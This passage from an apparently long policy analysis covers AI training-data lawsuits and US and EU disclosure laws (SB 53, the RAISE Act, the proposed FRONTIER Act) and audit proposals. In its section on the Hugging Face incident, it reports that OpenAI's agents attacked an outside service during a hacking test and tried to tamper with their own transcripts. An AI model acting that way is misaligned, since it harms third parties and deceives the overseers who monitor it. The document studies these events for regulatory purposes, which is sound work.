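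Anthropic had not volunteered anything this specific. Its system card for Claude 4, published a month before the ruling, describes the training data as a mix of public internet data, data from third parties, contractors and users, and synthetic data. The card may still be accurate, because the ruling doesn't identify which of the pirated books, if any, were used to train Claude 4. The EU template likewise covers only content used for training, so a developer could leave out a pirated library that it had downloaded and kept but never trained on.

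*Kadrey v. Meta* revealed how a company made such a decision. Meta's 2023 paper on its first Llama model had named Books3 as a source. For Llama 3, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Internal messages made public in January 2025 showed that employees knew the LibGen library was pirated, and that the team had approval to use it after raising the matter with "MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. Anyone could download LibGen, so "publicly available" was true in a sense, but few readers would have taken it to include a pirate library. The messages also showed the reasoning behind the choice of data, which Orr finds missing from official summaries.

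Meta had tried to keep some of this material sealed. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, writing that the company wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect business information from competitors. Courts can thus reject a company's redactions when the reason for them is poor, which METR could not do at Anthropic.

In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, the newspaper's lawyers and experts could search OpenAI's training data, but its readers could see only the court filings about the search. OpenAI had already become less open about its data. Its 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the sizes and shares of five datasets, though it called two of them only "Books1" and "Books2". Its 2023 GPT-4 report gave no such details. In the lawsuit, OpenAI provided the data for searching on computers that it controlled, under a court order that restricted what the lawyers and experts could disclose. In November 2024 the lawyers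 told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their results. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested.

Inspectors can miss copyrighted text even when they have direct access to training data. Shen and colleagues discuss *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, another case in which a court allowed copyright owners this access. A search for exact phrases would not find a paraphrase or translation of a book, and a developer who knew the search method could alter the text to avoid a match.

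### Why lawsuits reveal more, and why few people can rely on them

A plaintiff's lawyers can choose their questions after seeing the first answers, whereas a disclosure template has the same fields for every company. The lawyers can also compare a company's public statements with its private messages, including messages about whether to use a pirate library, which no company would volunteer on a form about "types of content". Witnesses who lie to the lawyers risk prosecution.

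But discovery is slow. The authors sued Meta in July 2023 and the ruling came in June 2025, by which time Meta had moved from the first Llama to Llama 4. Discovery is also expensive, since plaintiffs need lawyers for years and experts who can search trillions of words. Most novelists couldn't afford this alone, and someone who only suspects that a model was trained on their medical records may not know enough to sue at all.

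The evidence also covers only what the plaintiffs claim. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey* that meant books, so neither ruling describes any model's full training mixture or contains much information about private data. Chhabria decided *Kadrey* in Meta's favour, largely because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he stressed that his decision applied only to the thirteen of them.

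Settlements can stop any further evidence from coming out. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, about three months before a trial at which its employees might have testified in public. The settlement did produce a list of roughly 480,000 works that authors could search for their own books. This is close to the yes-or-no access that Shen and colleagues want, but the list covers only eligible works from the pirated library, not all of Anthropic's training data.

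The sums involved also explain why summaries are so vague. Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book, while the maximum penalty under AB 2013 is $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations, but a developer with hundreds of thousands of pirated books would probably risk far more by listing them than by writing a vague statement. The EU's fines come closer to matching that risk, with a maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

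Meta's experience shows how a lawsuit can discourage later disclosure. The writers who sued Meta in *Kadrey* knew to do so partly because the company had named Books3 in its first Llama paper, and they cited the paper in their complaint. Any company lawyer who reads that complaint has a good reason to recommend that the next paper describe its training data as "publicly available sources."

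## Laws on safety reports and independent audits

Readers can't tell from a summary of training data whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. California and New York have passed laws on these dangers, the European Union deals with them in a code of practice, and a bill in Congress would go further than either state's law. Under all of these, developers write most of the documents themselves. The biggest difference is who else sees the full version.

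### Who has to report what

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition only covers harm that results from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

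When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. Every three months, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of models.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment replaced its definition of a large developer, based on computing power, with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE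 Act)*. Much of the remaining text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, matches California's law word for word.

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The table compares the two state laws with the bill's text (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

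| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Public | Framework; report with each release | Same | Same, plus redacted audit reports |
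| Regulator only | Summaries on internal use; incident reports | Same | Same, plus unredacted copies |
| Outside assessment | None required | None required | Annual audit; for very large developers, also a licensed assessor |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for breaking these duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

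The state and federal thresholds treat well-funded laboratories with little revenue differently. A company that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would be exempt from most of the state duties but would count as large under the federal bill.

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, each model report must describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what developers must disclose about internal models. Developers therefore have to report on internal use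 but can largely choose what to say about it.

### What a developer may cut

SB 53 lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the full text for five years. New York's redaction clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026), has the same requirements. Neither clause requires the developer to show anyone the full text. A state attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

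Under the federal bill, developers would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Federal or state attorneys general could challenge redactions in the licensed assessors' reports as too broad, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. METR had no such recourse in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The draft bill is inconsistent about the annual audits. One clause gives officials only a redacted copy on request, while the general clause on redactions seems to entitle them to the unredacted one.

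The bill also adds protecting a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a reason for redacting. This would reasonably cover the details of a filter that attackers could evade if they knew how it worked, but it could also cover the fact that the filter works badly.

Rules on redactions do not apply to evidence that was never in the document. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring, and a law that requires only summaries lets a developer do the same.

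A ban on misleading statements addresses selective disclosure more directly. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's public claim that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" would probably fall under that exception, because it matched the company's best estimate. The federal bill would prohibit developers from knowingly conveying "a false impression", which describes misleading selective disclosure quite well. However, this ban would apply only to the report that accompanies a model's release, so it would not cover Anthropic's claim, which appeared in a separate risk report.

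### The Hugging Face attack as a test

Goyal and colleagues conclude that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger California's reporting duty, because the law covers only a "critical safety incident". SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
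| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right kind of event, but there is no sign of harm on the required scale |
| Loss of control causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

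Goyal and colleagues summarize the law as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation, but the exemption in the last row is narrower. It applies only if the developer designed the test to elicit the deception, and OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking. The outside investigators also examined how the agents had tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which looks a lot like deceiving whoever monitors them. The remaining question is whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge that. Although a cautious company would report such an incident, a less cautious one could plausibly justify not reporting it.

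New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped, because the RAISE Act defines incidents the same way. Under the federal bill, loss of control and unauthorized access to weights count as incidents even if nobody is killed or injured. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control of its agents. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could still dispute whether the term covers agents that break out of a test.

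The change would matter even more for theft. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's best model, SB 53 would not require the company to report it unless someone died or was hurt as a result.

Even the federal definition omits some serious failures. Anthropic's safeguards against help with biological weapons failed for eleven months, but no one had stolen weights, lost control of a model or suffered any known harm. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August risk report, yet none of these definitions clearly required an incident report. Both states can penalize a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer has no separate duty to report the breach.

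Another weakness is that audits and reports can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Reports published at release could not have caught it either. Under SB 53, a developer that uses a model only in-house does not have to publish a report on it, no matter how long that use continues.

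### How much the public can see of compliance

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders can check compliance with only part of it. They can see whether a developer has published a framework and whether its system cards contain the required summaries. The law exempts developers' quarterly summaries and incident reports from California's public records act, so outsiders can't request them and may be unable to tell whether a company filed them on time or at all.

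Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. It must anonymize and aggregate the information, so a report of three incidents wouldn't reveal whether one company was responsible for all of them. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so it has no track record yet. New York's first annual report on incidents is due a year later.

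Even the regulator may not know what is missing. SB 53 requires developers to send a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a developer that rarely assesses this risk has little to send. The developer can also replace the quarterly schedule with another it considers reasonable. New York requires its regulator to agree to such a change.

California protects employees who could fill in these gaps because they know which tests the company ran and left out of its report, which few outsiders ever learn. If an employee is responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, a developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

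### What the federal bill would add

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. In one, every large developer would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and talk to staff, but the developer could stop it from copying or removing material. The audit would not catch a developer that had promised very little, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

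Very large developers would also hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The organization would report at least every six months and would cover internal use. It would have to describe any material limits on its access, which the reports scored by Staufer and colleagues seldom did. Each report would have to go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the text before officials saw it. OpenAI, by contrast, commented on METR's draft about Hugging Face before publication.

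The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce earlier findings. That would address one of the main problems with METR's November study, which is that nobody outside Anthropic can currently repeat it.

Under the bill, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A developer that violated an order would risk a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. The summary also says the bill would override closely related state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Supporters of strong disclosure rules would therefore lose existing state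 laws in exchange for a federal system that depends heavily on how officials run it.

Under the bill, very large developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on the work. If the Under Secretary never licensed an assessor, the requirement to hire one would never take effect.

The standard of adequacy is also weak. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits were $20 billion. Most people exposed to that risk would probably want a stricter rule.

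### Promises and a secret framework

For now, most outside review in the United States depends on companies' promises, and no law stops a company from weakening them. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies said they would give outside evaluators access close to an employee's. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, and said that this fulfilled its commitments under a separate accord between the White House and developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that claim plausible and approves of the assessors, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12.

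The administration also has an unpublished framework for testing advanced models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and in September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything of interest was redacted. Marcus learned little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The nonprofit's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

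The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The Information describes the framework as voluntary, and Marcus as a way to decide which models developers can release. Without the text, the public can't tell which description is more accurate.

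The government may have good reason to keep its test questions secret, but not to hide which kinds of danger it tests for, what counts as failure, or what happens to a model that fails. Readers learn little from a company's statement that its model passed the government's tests if they don't know what passing means.

### What to ask about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about the models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. They include models that are also on sale, because a public product can do risky work inside the company too. Their questions fall into four groups:

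| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model differ from public ones? What share of the company's internal AI use does it account for? |
| Use | Does it work unsupervised for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? |
| Safeguards | Has anyone tested whether the model can consistently fool its monitors? |
| Governance | Who may use the model, and what may they not use it for? |

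The questions about human review are the most useful, because the answers are facts that a company should know and that readers can compare across reports. The benchmark questions will become less useful over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest using scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, tests of AI research and programming, but acknowledge that the best models may be approaching the top of the scale.

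Charnock and colleagues also take companies' objections seriously. If a company suddenly shifted computing power to internal models, rivals could infer that it was automating its research and might feel pressure to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing rough or delayed figures and giving exact ones to regulators or auditors. They admit that this cannot fully protect a company from embarrassment when it reports something alarming. But embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, because it is one of the ways disclosure improves behaviour.

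### Auditors who see what the public cannot

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that public disclosure will never be enough, because many safety details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to examine whole companies, including staff decisions, security and internal models, and then publish their conclusions. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a redacted or summarized version.

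Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for leading developers, auditors get more confidential material and take less on trust. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. Readers of a favorable audit should therefore ask how much the auditor had to take on trust.

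They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model or a different monitoring system can make a report obsolete within weeks. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that might do this auditing, so they have an interest in the proposal. But at least one case supports their conclusion. METR found a counting error in Anthropic's survey only because it had seen confidential results.

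Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that evaluators' new access to companies produces useful results. The November assessment of Anthropic supports the title's claim, because METR's staff had excellent access for eleven weeks but readers got a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. An evaluator with poor access can also publish everything it has without answering the important question.

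Some evaluators have suggested ways to turn access into evidence. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. That would help readers a good deal unless the developer chooses all the claims, because it could then offer only those it was sure evaluators would verify.

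### Objections to mandatory audits

*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that industry critics have attacked the audit and data-sharing duties in an earlier draft of the federal bill. Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. A developer that only just qualifies as very large spends an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI. Fifty assessors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, less than 1% of that. A shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. Organizations such as METR are small, and a law that suddenly required audits everywhere might produce a lot of poor ones.

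Trade secrecy is a weak objection to confidential audits because companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Publication is a harder case when a secret is also evidence of danger, such as the speed of a company's research. A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish a rough range and let an official check it against the exact figure.

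Security is a better objection than cost, because a government office that held every developer's unredacted reports would be an obvious target for spies, and so would the auditors. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, much as the bill allows for annual audits. The developer would have to preserve those records so that others could check the officials' judgment later.

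Even supporters of audits acknowledge that they can become box-ticking. SB 53 may encourage this because it penalizes developers for breaking their frameworks but lets them decide most of what the frameworks contain, which makes a vague promise safer for them than a precise one. The best remedy is to let assessors choose their own tests, because a developer can't prepare the paperwork for a test it doesn't know about.

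The last objection is that companies will capture their auditors. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* argues that evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and confidentiality terms, and that warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. A commenter on the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* replied that some movement of staff between regulators and industry is inevitable because expertise is rare. The commenter was more troubled that evaluators might fear losing access if they spoke out. METR has admitted that it worried about future invitations, which supports this point.

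A legal right of access would remove much but not all of that fear. Under the federal bill, a developer would have to show its assessor the records, but it would still choose and pay the assessor, and could presumably hire a more lenient one next time. The bill requires assessors to show their independence from the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. Brundage and colleagues also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

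### Seven features to look for

These laws and proposals, together with the disputes over earlier reports, suggest seven features by which to judge a disclosure mandate:

| Feature | What it prevents | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of items | Companies choosing their own subjects | Broad headings only | Broad headings, with minimum rules for frameworks |
| Reporting of all tests run | Publishing only the best results | Partly | Partly |
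| A reason for each redaction | Cuts made to avoid embarrassment | Yes, where stating it is safe | Yes |
| Someone outside who sees the full version | Reasons that nobody can check | Not required | Yes |
| An assessor's right to publish its conclusions | Companies suppressing bad findings | No | Partly |
| Timing that covers internal use | Months of unreported risk before release | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries and regular assessments |
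| Sanctions | Companies ignoring the law | Modest | Potentially heavy |

A fixed list makes reports comparable, but it can't anticipate every danger. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, offer a useful supplement from corporate reporting, where companies must disclose anything material. Information is material if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. Under this rule, Anthropic might have had to publish its view that it could plausibly have passed a factor of two. A mandate still needs the list, because companies and their critics will disagree about what is material.

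None of the American texts requires developers to report every test. All three cover the assessments a developer conducted under its own framework, and a developer could read that as excluding informal tests or tests of an earlier version of the model. A better rule would require developers to list every dangerous-capability test they started, with the model version, the number of attempts and whether the test was finished. They could keep the dangerous details private. If the law also required certain tests, a developer couldn't shorten the list by skipping them.

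In their contracts with evaluators, companies have resisted the right to publish more than any other feature. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the open letter that more than 100 experts signed, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. The federal bill would ban payment that depends on the results of the annual audit, but it leaves publication to the developer, which must post a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. Letting the assessor write and publish the summary would be a small change, and it would stop the developer from making a bad report look better than it is.

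The sanctions differ more than the headline figures suggest. In California, a developer that withheld a required report for 60 days could be fined at most $1 million if a court treated the delay as a single violation. That is no more than 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law counts as large. Under the federal bill, the same delay could cost $60 million.
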